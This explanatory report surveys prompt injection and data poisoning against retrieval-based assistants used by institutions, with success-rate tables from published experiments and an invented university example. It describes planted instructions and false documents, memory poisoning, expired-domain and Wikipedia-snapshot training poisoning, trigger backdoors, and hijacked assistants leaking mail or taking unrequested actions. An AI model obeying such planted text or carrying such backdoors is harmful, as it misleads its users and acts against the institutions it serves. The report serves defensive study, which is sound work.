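# Data poisoning and adversarial prompts against AI assistants used by institutions

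## How assistants that look things up work, and where they can be attacked

Data poisoning and prompt injection both use text to attack AI systems. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters material that a system learns from or consults for its answers. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where the system will read them and may follow them. Both can be used against retrieval-based assistants, which fetch passages from documents, mail or the web and use them to answer questions. Companies, hospitals, courts, universities and public bodies now use such assistants.

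The core of such an assistant is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. On its own, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, which stops at some date and includes nothing about, say, one employer's rules on leave. The assistant therefore looks up the missing information, a step called retrieval.

### From document to answer

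Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the design its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that passages on similar subjects lie near one another. A second network turned the question into a vector of the same kind. The retriever, which picks the few passages closest in meaning to the question, scored each passage by the inner product of the two vectors (multiplying them number by number and adding up the results). It kept the k best passages, with k set to 5 or 10 in training. The researchers combined a passage with the question by joining the two texts end to end.

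Lewis and colleagues noted the advantage of being able to update what the system knew by swapping in a newer set of documents, without retraining. This also means that anyone else who can change the documents can change the answers.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in two steps. First, the retriever searches the knowledge base, which is the assistant's collection of documents, for the k texts that score highest against the question. The model then receives the question together with those texts and writes the answer. An attacker who works through documents therefore has to get a text retrieved and get the model to follow it.

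Commercial versions add refinements to the same basic design. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference page lists a default passage length of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours, so nearly every line of a long file appears in two passages. OpenAI's file-search tool for developers rewrites the user's question, splits a complicated one into several searches, looks for exact words as well as similar meanings, and re-ranks the results. By default it gives the model up to 20 passages, or 16,000 tokens at full length. Microsoft describes a similar mix of exact-word and meaning-based search for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software.

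To illustrate the stages, suppose a university runs an assistant for its staff, and a lecturer asks it how much maternity leave she can take on full pay. The correct answer is eighteen weeks.

Months earlier, the university's software collected the personnel office's policy pages, the departments' shared drives, a benefits guide from the payroll supplier and the staff's mail. It split all this into passages, one of which contains the rule about eighteen weeks. Splitting can separate a passage from its heading, its date or the notice that a newer version has replaced it. The software then computed a vector for each passage and stored it in an index.

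The lecturer never used the words "parental leave", but the vector of her question is still close to the policy's. The retriever fetches five passages: the current rule, a list of exceptions, a superseded rule from some years back, a page of the supplier's guide and a paragraph from a newsletter. These go into the context, which is all the text the model receives at once, along with her question and the instructions of the operator (here the university), which tell the assistant to answer from official sources and cite them. The model writes that she has eighteen weeks and links to the policy. If the university has also given it tools, which are functions that let it send mail or fill in forms, it may then file the request. An agent is an assistant that carries out a series of such actions.

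Nothing in this chain checked whether a passage was true. The retriever measures closeness to the question, and a false rule about parental leave is just as close as the real one. There may also be few other relevant passages for the retriever to choose from. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 ordinary questions through a system with no attacker and had a language model judge the relevance of the five passages fetched for each. For most questions, the model judged fewer than three to be relevant.

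### Who can write to each source

Microsoft's user guide *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and whatever the user attaches. Microsoft explains elsewhere that Copilot draws on the organisation's data that the individual user may already open. This rule is a sensible protection against snooping, but it doesn't restrict who can write that data, so it doesn't prevent poisoning. Copilot can draw on a stranger's email, for example, because the recipient may open it.

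For the invented university, the writers look like this:

| Source | Who can put text there | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel policy pages | A few staff in the personnel office | Review before publication |
| Shared drives and chats | Any member of staff, or a thief with a staff password | A login |
| Supplier's benefits guide | The supplier and its contractors | A contract, perhaps a glance at the file |
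| Mailboxes and calendars | Anyone who has the address | A spam filter |
| Web pages | The public | The search engine's ranking |

Organisations tend to think of attackers as outsiders, so the second row is easy to underrate. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) considers a disgruntled employee who can only save a document on the company drive and share it, and who has no rights over her victim's other files. The paper also reports that a document could keep altering Copilot's answers after its owner had deleted it, so removing a source does not always correct the assistant's answers at once.

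For the last row, Zhang and colleagues point out that many systems draw on sites the public can edit, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Which rows matter depends on what the operator has connected to the assistant. An assistant confined to the reviewed policy pages gives an outsider few ways to attack it, but it is also less useful.

### One stream of text

So far the trouble is that a document may be false. There is a second trouble, which comes from the model itself.

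Older software had a version of this problem, which is now largely under control. Attackers used to type commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into web forms meant for a name or a date, and the database ran them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never treat the data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model only predicts the next token from the text it receives, whether that text is an order or a document. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise traces many weaknesses of these applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through one channel.

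Developers usually use tags to divide a model's input into roles, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The operator's text carries the most authority, and the user's carries less. The model should treat outside material, such as a web page, as information and not as instructions. But the tags are also tokens in the input, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by the tag around it.

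*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points to a cause in the first step of processing. A conventional model represents a word by the same vector whether the word belongs to an instruction or to a document under discussion, so it has to infer which from the context. The paper cites an earlier experiment, also led by Zverev, that measured how well models do this. The researchers placed an unrelated instruction sometimes in the part of a prompt reserved for instructions and sometimes in the part reserved for data. A model that kept the two apart would follow the instruction only in the first position, but none of the models tested did so reliably. Researchers still dispute whether better training or a different architecture can make models separate instructions from data.

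In the university's case, suppose the supplier's guide contains a sentence telling the assistant to send staff to a particular website. The model receives that sentence in the same stream of text as the university's own instructions. Training has given the model a tendency not to follow such a sentence, but nothing in how the model works prevents it from doing so.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

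A direct prompt injection is a message in which a user tries to make an assistant break its operator's instructions. For example, a lecturer might try to talk the staff assistant into revealing its confidential settings. The attacker needs only what NIST calls "query access", the ability to ask the system questions.

An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in content that the assistant reads while working for someone other than the attacker. The attacker needs "resource control", the ability to change something the assistant will read, but may never interact with the assistant. The user is often the one harmed. A hidden instruction is planted text that software can read but a human reader does not see. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview.

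*Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), was the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, most people had thought of prompt injection as something users did to their own chatbot. The paper sorts the ways planted text can reach an assistant: the assistant finds it by searching, an attacker sends it by email, or a user is tricked into pasting it in. The team built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, mail and memory. They also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, by having it read web pages stored on the team's own computers. Bing Chat acted on planted text that the user could not see. Its filters stopped some instructions when a user typed them into the chat, but it accepted the same instructions from a web page.

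The paper gives strong evidence of which attacks are possible, but Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often they succeed. They kept their planted text off the public web to avoid affecting other people. They report that their first drafts often worked, even with spelling mistakes. One family of attacks, against a tool that completes programmers' code, became much less effective inside larger programs. The models are now more than three years old, but the paper's account of how attackers can get in and what they might want still applies.

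### Poisoned documents, poisoned training, poisoned memory

Knowledge-base poisoning means adding or altering documents so that the assistant retrieves them and gives a wrong answer. NIST classifies it as indirect prompt injection and gives the PoisonedRAG experiments as its example. This makes sense if attacks are grouped by the access they require, since both kinds require control over something the assistant reads. But they can work differently, because a poisoned document need not contain any instructions. It can falsely state, in the wording of a policy, that parental leave is eight weeks, and the assistant can repeat the error while working as intended.

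The experiment in *ConfusedPilot* compares a false document with and without added instructions. In a fictional company, a saleswoman wrote a false sales report to compete with her manager's genuine one. When a director asked Copilot about sales, it presented and linked to both reports, so anyone reading the answer would have seen that something was wrong. RoyChowdhury and colleagues counted this as a failed attack. When they added instructions to the false document, Copilot answered from it alone. In a variant, the planted text stopped Copilot from citing its sources.

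This was one product in 2024, demonstrated on scripted questions, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work. A false document could still do harm on its own. The director was lucky that the retriever also fetched the true report, because nothing else in the context would have contradicted the false one. The two attacks also call for different defences. Software that scans for text resembling an order may catch the instruction, but it has no basis for stopping a sober, false paragraph about leave. However, a false document can mislead only on its own subject, while an instruction that the model obeys can affect anything the assistant has access to. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when it uses its powers on behalf of an attacker who lacks them.

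Training-data poisoning corrupts the text from which a model learns, and so the model itself. The attacker has to act before or during training, for instance by planting pages that a developer will later collect. NIST notes that some training sets are lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy lapsed domains and replace their content. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that attacks on the knowledge base are easier to mount and harder to trace, since they leave the model unchanged. The claim that they are easier is convincing, because sharing a file takes less effort than influencing a training run. The claim that they are harder to trace is doubtful, because an administrator who suspects a document can look it up and delete it, while nobody can inspect a model and tell which of its billions of numbers came from a bad page.

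The last place an attacker can hide something is the assistant's memory. Many assistants now save notes about a user and bring them back in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) describes memory poisoning as an outsider injecting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into these notes, which the assistant then treats as the user's own preferences. Greshake's team showed a small version in 2023, using a mock application that saved planted text and retrieved it from its notes after a reset. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content planted false memories in commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that these memories could come back after the original text had gone. For example, the lecturer's assistant could read a web page in May and save a note that she prefers a certain insurer. In September, that note could influence an answer about health cover, with no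 trace of the page in the conversation.

The effect of a planted memory depends a good deal on the agent's design. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes loads its saved memory into the operator-level instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the model calls a search tool. When the planted facts fitted the agents' own rules about what to save, the attack succeeded 64.5% of the time on Hermes and 8.3% on OpenClaw. Once a false memory was saved, it surfaced in a later session 42.1% of the time on Hermes and 5.9% on OpenClaw. The two products differ in other ways, so the loading rule may not explain the whole gap.

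### What an attacker may want

NIST groups the aims of indirect injection under integrity, availability and privacy, and counts the hijacking of an agent under integrity. For an institution it is more practical to treat actions separately, which gives four goals:

- A wrong answer. The lecturer reads that she has eight weeks. Greshake's team had Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize.
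- No answer. The assistant stalls, or reports that it can find nothing on leave. In the 2023 tests, planted text set Bing Chat to long background tasks until it timed out.
- Exfiltration, the sending of private data to an outsider. The assistant has the lecturer's mail in reach, and a web address that it opens or displays can carry a piece of that mail to whoever owns the site.
- An unauthorised action. The assistant files a form or sends a message that nobody asked for. One of Greshake's mock assistants read an email and forwarded the planted text in it to the user's contacts.

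The first two require only the ability to answer. An assistant with no access to private data has little to leak, and one with no tools cannot send or file anything. Connecting an assistant to a mailbox or a payroll system therefore increases the harm an attack could do, even if the model becomes no easier to fool.

### Attempt, success and harm

Reports about these attacks mix up attempts, successes and harm. An attack succeeds when the assistant complies, and it causes harm when someone suffers a loss. If a person with access to the shared drive plants a false leave policy, that is an attempt. It succeeds if the assistant tells the lecturer she has eight weeks. It harms her if she goes back to work ten weeks early, but not if she rings the personnel office first.

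The chance that an attempt ends in harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(planted text reaches the context) × P(assistant complies, given that) × P(someone loses by it, given that)

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targeted questions, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Studies differ in which factors this rate covers. Suppose the false policy reaches the context for one leave question in ten, and the model repeats it half the time when it does. The success rate against the university is then 5%, but an experiment that puts the same passage straight into the context will report 50%. Both figures are correct, but the second doesn't measure how hard it is to get the passage into the context. The rate also depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, will often achieve a higher rate than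 a fixed list of older attacks.

Laboratory experiments and staged competitions measure whether attacks succeed under conditions the organisers set. In a proof of concept, researchers show that an attack works on a product, but there is no victim. False web pages that appear in the answers of live assistants show that attacks succeed in ordinary use, though they are seldom tied to a known loss. Only a confirmed incident, with an account of what an organisation lost, establishes harm.

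Counts of planted text record attempts, whether or not they succeed. In 2026, Google searched an archive of the public web for such text and described what it found as attempts that would manipulate AI systems "if successful". Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. Most were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page but also told the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft's post opens with a finance chief who clicks such a button and, weeks later, commits millions to the supplier that the assistant now favours. The supplier is fictitious, and Microsoft names no real buyer who lost money this way.

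## Laboratory experiments on poisoned document collections

Researchers measure how often poisoning succeeds by building their own retrieval-based assistant, planting texts in its knowledge base and counting the answers that change. Much of this work follows *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, 2025). Its main result was that five planted texts per question, in collections of millions of texts, made the assistant give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. How well this result would apply to a hospital or a university depends on the conditions of the experiment, several of which later teams have changed.

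### What the attacker knows

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a question and a wrong answer to it. In the paper's running example, the question is who heads OpenAI and the chosen answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few texts to the collection for each such question, but can't read the existing texts, inspect the language model or send it questions. In the black-box version of the experiment, the attacker can't access the retriever either. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the retriever, as anyone could if a product used a publicly released one, which NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

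The attacker starts with only the question and the ability to write to the collection. Zou and colleagues defend assuming write access by citing an earlier study, which estimated that malicious editors could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. They also mention fake news, websites that attackers host, and company insiders.

### Two conditions for success

Write D for the clean collection, Γ for the planted texts, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) for the k passages that the retriever picks for question Q from the two together. For M targeted questions, each with a chosen answer R, the attack success rate is

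success rate = (1/M) × Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the model's answer matches the chosen one and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants this to be as high as possible but can see neither D nor the model. Zou and colleagues therefore aim at two simpler conditions for each planted text P:

- Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). The text must be among the k passages retrieved for the question.
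- Generation condition: LLM(Q, {P}) = R. Given that text alone, the model must produce the chosen answer.

Older attacks that met only one condition, either being retrieved or steering the model, rarely worked. On one of the question sets, texts written only to be retrieved filled all five places in the results but produced the attacker's chosen answer just 3% of the time. Texts written only to steer the model were never retrieved, and the model gave the chosen answer 2% of the time.

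The paper calls both conditions necessary. Retrieval plainly is, since a passage that the model never sees can't change its answer. The generation condition is more like a rehearsal. It tests the text alone, whereas in use the text usually arrives with others, and some of those may be true. In the longer 2024 version of the paper, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured what happens then, by varying how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. These are the black-box success rates on the three question sets:

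| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When one of the five passages is planted, the model gives the planted answer about half the time. Most of the other four passages are usually irrelevant. If only one of them contains the right answer, the model is choosing between one true passage and one false one, so a rate near half is roughly what one would expect.

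### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) has 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, has 5,233,329 passages, also from Wikipedia. MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 passages from the web. The researchers had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question and planted five texts per question among the passages. The retriever passed the five best matches to the model. Before the attack, the assistant correctly answered 70% of the questions from NQ, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO.

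The black-box attack on Google's PaLM 2 succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three question sets. Across all eight models tested, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, black-box success rates were between 88% and 99%. White-box attacks, in which the attacker had a copy of the retriever, succeeded 74% to 99% of the time, so the copy helped less than one might expect.

The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because the researchers counted any reply that contained the attacker's chosen answer. In one such reply, the model wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on NQ fell from 97% to 92%.

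Five planted texts make up 0.00019% of the NQ collection, or about one text in 536,000. In MS-MARCO they are about one in 1.8 million. These proportions understate the attack because the model receives only five passages, and on NQ 96% of those passages were planted. The attacker has to compete only with the few texts closest to the question, so a collection's size alone offers little protection. When Zou and colleagues built a chatbot on 21 million Wikipedia passages, black-box attacks still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

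The same mechanism largely limits the attack to the targeted questions. When the team asked 1,000 questions it had not targeted, the retriever fetched a planted text for 0.3% of them in the black-box setting, and none of the answers changed. An attacker would need about 500 texts to corrupt a hundred unrelated answers this way.

Much of the result also takes no special technique. One comparison attack used plain false statements and did nothing to help them get retrieved. It reached 69% on NQ, 57% on MS-MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA, where PoisonedRAG itself reached 99%.

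More elaborate assistants resisted somewhat better. Two designs that assess the retrieved passages before using them still gave the attacker's chosen answer for 73% to 87% of questions under the black-box attack. An agent that searched in several steps gave it for 72% of questions on NQ, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO.

### One planted text

An administrator might notice five texts on one narrow question, and that many texts leave little room in the search results for true passages. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to one text per question. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG's black-box success rate fell to between 52% and 83%, depending on the question set and the model. The two versions of their own attack, CorruptRAG-AS and CorruptRAG-AK, reached 84% to 98% on four OpenAI models.

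CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer as well as the question. This adds little difficulty, because anyone can look up a public fact and any employee can find out the real parental leave policy.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, reached a similar result with a different method, aimed particularly at questions that combine several facts. They tested six models on the same question lists as PoisonedRAG and report average success rates of 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on NQ with a single poisoned document. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document, scored between 25% and 69% in their tests.

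*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents the most recent single-document attack, reports success rates of 61% to 91% on four small open models, but the tests didn't search the full collections. The NQ index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the passages were planted. The planted share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS-MARCO. Success was lowest on MS-MARCO, at 61% to 63%, though the question sets also differ in other ways. Lu and colleagues warn against reading their results as measurements on the full collections, and each figure comes from a single run. They also tested HotpotQA indexes of up to 100,000 passages, and their attack's success varied less with index size than that of CorruptRAG-AS.

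Success rates can differ widely between laboratories. CorruptRAG-AS succeeded on 89% to 97% of NQ questions in the paper that introduced it, but on 47% to 58% in Lu's. The two papers used different models, document collections and scoring methods. All three papers found that one poisoned document can be enough for an attack to succeed.

In Zhang's experiments, a single text telling the model what to answer succeeded 64% to 95% of the time, close to the rates for false statements. When the team had a language model screen the passages for attacks, these planted orders succeeded 6% of the time on NQ, while both versions of CorruptRAG, which uses false statements, stayed above 90%.

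Attacks that give the model instructions also depend more on which model they target than attacks that plant false statements do. Chang and colleagues tested HijackRAG, an earlier attack that combines text designed to be retrieved with an explicit instruction. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 77% of the time against GPT-4 and 22% against Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. On the same questions, the success rate of PoisonedRAG, which plants false statements, ranged only from 49% to 69% across the six models.

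### When true passages compete

In the original NQ collection, the retriever usually finds only one passage with the right answer. Many real collections contain the same information in more places. A university's leave rule might appear in the policy, the staff handbook, a list of common questions and an old newsletter.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how much this matters. The benchmark runs 13 published attacks on five question sets, and then on two enlarged versions of each set, with a medium or a large number of extra passages that contain the correct answer. The model was GPT-4o-mini, and the retriever again supplied five passages. These are the success rates for black-box PoisonedRAG and for CorruptRAG-AK, the attack that held up best:

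| Question set | PoisonedRAG: original, medium, large | CorruptRAG-AK: original, medium, large |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 62%, 11%, 3% | 88%, 50%, 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81%, 20%, 5% | 99%, 47%, 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81%, 30%, 8% | 96%, 66%, 44% |
| BoolQ | 65%, 35%, 11% | 91%, 48%, 18% |
| SQuAD | 91%, 21%, 4% | 96%, 65%, 33% |

Repeating true information in extra passages reduces PoisonedRAG's success more than any other change in these experiments. The extra passages push planted ones out of the top five and contradict any that remain. However, CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded on 44% of MS-MARCO questions in the largest version.

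The CorruptRAG column probably doesn't show the effect of a single planted document, because the attacker must have planted several texts per question. When five passages are retrieved, one planted text can score at most 0.33 on the benchmark's measure of retrieval, but CorruptRAG-AK scored 0.95 on the original NQ. A single document would presumably do worse, because it would compete with more true passages.

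The benchmark also covers attacks that try to make the assistant reply that it doesn't know. Three of these succeeded on 59% to 87% of the original NQ questions, but on only 1% to 5% once the collection had a medium number of extra true passages. Other attacks are meant to block answers to every question that contains a certain word, so the attacker doesn't need to know the question. One of these, AgentPoison, had a success rate of 99% on NQ, while another, Phantom, had a rate of 0%, although the researchers report that they reproduced it faithfully.

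Competing passages also explain why retrieving more text has mixed effects, since it helps when there are more true passages to find. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages instead of five, only about a tenth of them were planted, yet the black-box attack succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that on the original NQ, most attacks worked about equally well however many passages the system retrieved, because the additional ones were mostly irrelevant. On the enlarged sets, retrieving more passages brought in more planted texts and more true ones, and most attacks didn't succeed more often.

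Models differ in how they resolve conflicts between sources. Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, and gave the models true documents mixed with copies in which they had changed the answer. GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9% of the time when half the documents were true and 2.5% of the time when three quarters were. GPT-3.5's rates were 37.6% and 7.6%. When the team reworked the false documents to be more persuasive, GPT-4o's rates rose to 55.5% and 46.1%, so a majority of true documents may not keep a model from giving the false answer if the forgeries are persuasive.

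### Re-ranking

Most of these experiments used a retriever without a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the passages by relevance. Commercial systems, including OpenAI's file-search tool, often add one.

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of re-ranking. Their retriever fetched 100 candidates, and the re-ranker kept five. They trained the re-ranker on 1,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of attacks, and planted five texts for each of 500 targeted questions. On NQ, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 writing the answers, the success rate of PoisonedRAG's black-box attack fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, that of CorruptRAG-AS from 85.8% to 3.0%, and that of planted orders from 67.2% to 2.4%.

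Yang and colleagues then designed an attack with the re-ranker in mind. It reached 72.2% when the attacker had a copy of the re-ranker and 63.0% without one. With one planted text instead of five, the stronger version reached 58.6% on NQ and 31.6% on MS-MARCO. These results suggest that a re-ranker is much less effective against attackers who adapt to it than against attacks designed without it in mind, many of which it stops.

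Two details make these numbers hard to apply to a real product. Before re-ranking, the team adjusted all the candidate passages to cancel an advantage that planted texts tend to have, so an operator who only switches on a re-ranker may see a smaller benefit. The assistant was also so inaccurate that most institutions would probably not give it to their staff. With no attack under way, it answered 33% of the NQ questions correctly without the re-ranker and 37% with it.

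### The wording of the question and the choice of model

All the attacks on particular answers assume that the attacker knows the question, but they usually still work when it is worded differently. When Zou and colleagues rephrased each question after planting the texts, the success rate of their black-box attack fell from 97% to 87% on NQ, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The attack in *One Shot Dominance* never lost more than six points to rephrasing, and on HotpotQA it sometimes gained a few.

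These rephrasings kept the meaning of the question. Attackers have more difficulty anticipating a related question that asks for something else. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a text designed to make the assistant answer "the nineteenth" when asked which century we live in may fail if the user asks whether we live in the nineteenth century. They designed CorruptRAG-AK partly to fix this.

Attacks also succeed less often when a question follows earlier conversation. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with three rounds of related discussion before each targeted question. Their attack's success rate fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS-MARCO and from 74% to 57% on NQ. They suggest that the earlier discussion may support the correct answer. Planted texts were also less effective in the benchmark when the assistant used the conversation to rewrite each question before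 searching. Another design in the benchmark skips the search when the model seems not to need it, which avoids some planted passages.

Larger models are not reliably safer. In the PoisonedRAG tests on NQ, GPT-4 and the smallest Llama 2 model both gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. CorruptRAG's results provide some evidence that size helps, with attack success rates of 84% to 89% for GPT-4o and 92% to 98% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. How a developer trains its models may matter more than their size. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested ten models on NQ, including several from early 2025, and found all of them vulnerable, though Anthropic's Claude was markedly more resistant than the others.

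The age of the models limits all these findings. The main experiments in the two papers from 2026 used models released in 2024 and 2025, with four to nine billion parameters. These are far weaker than the models a large organisation can now buy. The results for Claude suggest that a model can learn to treat retrieved passages more cautiously, but they don't show whether newer models in general do so.

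### From question sets to institutions

These experiments cover only part of the chain from attempt to harm. They measure whether the planted text reaches the model's context and whether the model then repeats it. They assume that the text is already in the collection, that somebody asks the targeted question, and that this person is allowed to see the planted document. They end when the model answers, so they don't test whether a user would doubt the answer.

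Each of these omissions makes the laboratory rate higher than the rate per attempt in an institution. If staff review rejects nine planted documents in ten, for example, a success rate of 90% becomes 9%. Access rights can have a similar effect, because a poisoned file in one employee's private folder can't mislead a colleague whose assistant has no permission to open it. Chang and colleagues say that private collections with strict access controls, and fields with strict checks on content, need further study. Defences built against poisoning lower the rates further, though unevenly.

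Other differences favour the attacker. The questions in these tests mostly concern public facts, such as who wrote the theme from *Mission: Impossible*, which the model may have learned in training. It can't have learned how many weeks of leave a particular university gives, so it has to rely on the retrieved passages. An institution may also have only one correct document on a subject, or none that the retriever finds, which is closer to the original NQ than to the enlarged versions. The assumption that the attacker knows the question is also fairly reasonable here, because anyone who works at the university can guess that staff will ask about parental leave, and rephrasing the question lowers the attack's success rate by only a few points.

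How far the 90% overstates the danger depends on the document collection. For a reviewed set of policy pages with a lot of repetition, the laboratory rates probably overstate it greatly. For a subject that few documents cover, on a shared drive that every employee can write to, the rates may be fairly accurate for an attacker who already has a login.

Tests on complete products would settle more of this than further question sets. Zou and colleagues assembled the systems they call real-world applications themselves, including the Wikipedia chatbot, which ran on a December 2018 copy of the encyclopedia. Lu and colleagues also kept their planted documents out of commercial systems, and they list production-grade systems among the things still to test. The nearest comparison is the *ConfusedPilot* demonstration on Microsoft's Copilot, but it reports no success rate to compare with the laboratory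 rates. Its plain false report failed to displace the true one, a worse outcome for the attacker than the best single-document results would suggest.

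## Experiments on poisoned training data

Poisoned training data, unlike a poisoned document, can mislead an assistant without being retrieved. If a false claim about a drug's safety enters the training data of a hospital's model, the model may repeat the claim with no document in its context. The error appears only after a developer has trained a new model on that data and the hospital has adopted it. Deleting the original web page then does not fix the model, which may need to be retrained from scratch.

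Attackers can target different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a vast body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some institutions then fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of their own examples. At any stage, an attacker may try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor.

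### Getting text into the training data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could do this in practice. They examined ten datasets, mostly of captioned images, whose publishers distribute only a list of web addresses. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and change the images on it, as NIST describes. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. They bought several domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

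The second attack by Carlini and colleagues targeted Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. Volunteers reverse most vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot stays in that copy permanently. Wikipedia copied articles into the snapshot in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed the edit. The 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia that Zou and colleagues cite comes from this study. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six added checks that a downloaded file matches the original.

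### The 250-document experiment

Whether an attacker who controls a few pages can poison a model depends on how many poisoned documents are needed. Earlier experiments let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

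The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as much text. They ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

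The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the phrase, then random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages with and without the phrase and measured the perplexity of its output, which is higher when the tokens are less probable. If the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded.

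One hundred documents were not enough to poison a model of any size. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that the additional clean text could dilute the poison, but that larger models offset this by needing fewer examples to learn something.

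The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model learned to follow instructions. For an institution, gibberish would be more of a nuisance than a danger. In Anthropic's example, someone places the trigger on a website, and an assistant that retrieves the page stops giving usable answers. In a smaller experiment, the team planted a backdoor that switched a partly trained model from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the text.

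### More damaging faults

A backdoor that leaks files or gives false advice would have to survive post-training. The 250-document study did not test this, and Souly and colleagues state that they therefore did not demonstrate a complete attack. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened their German backdoor. Anthropic adds that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce flawed code or bypass safety training. It also says the number of documents needed may not stay constant for these behaviours or for larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the 250-document result makes an exfiltration backdoor more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant one in a leading model.

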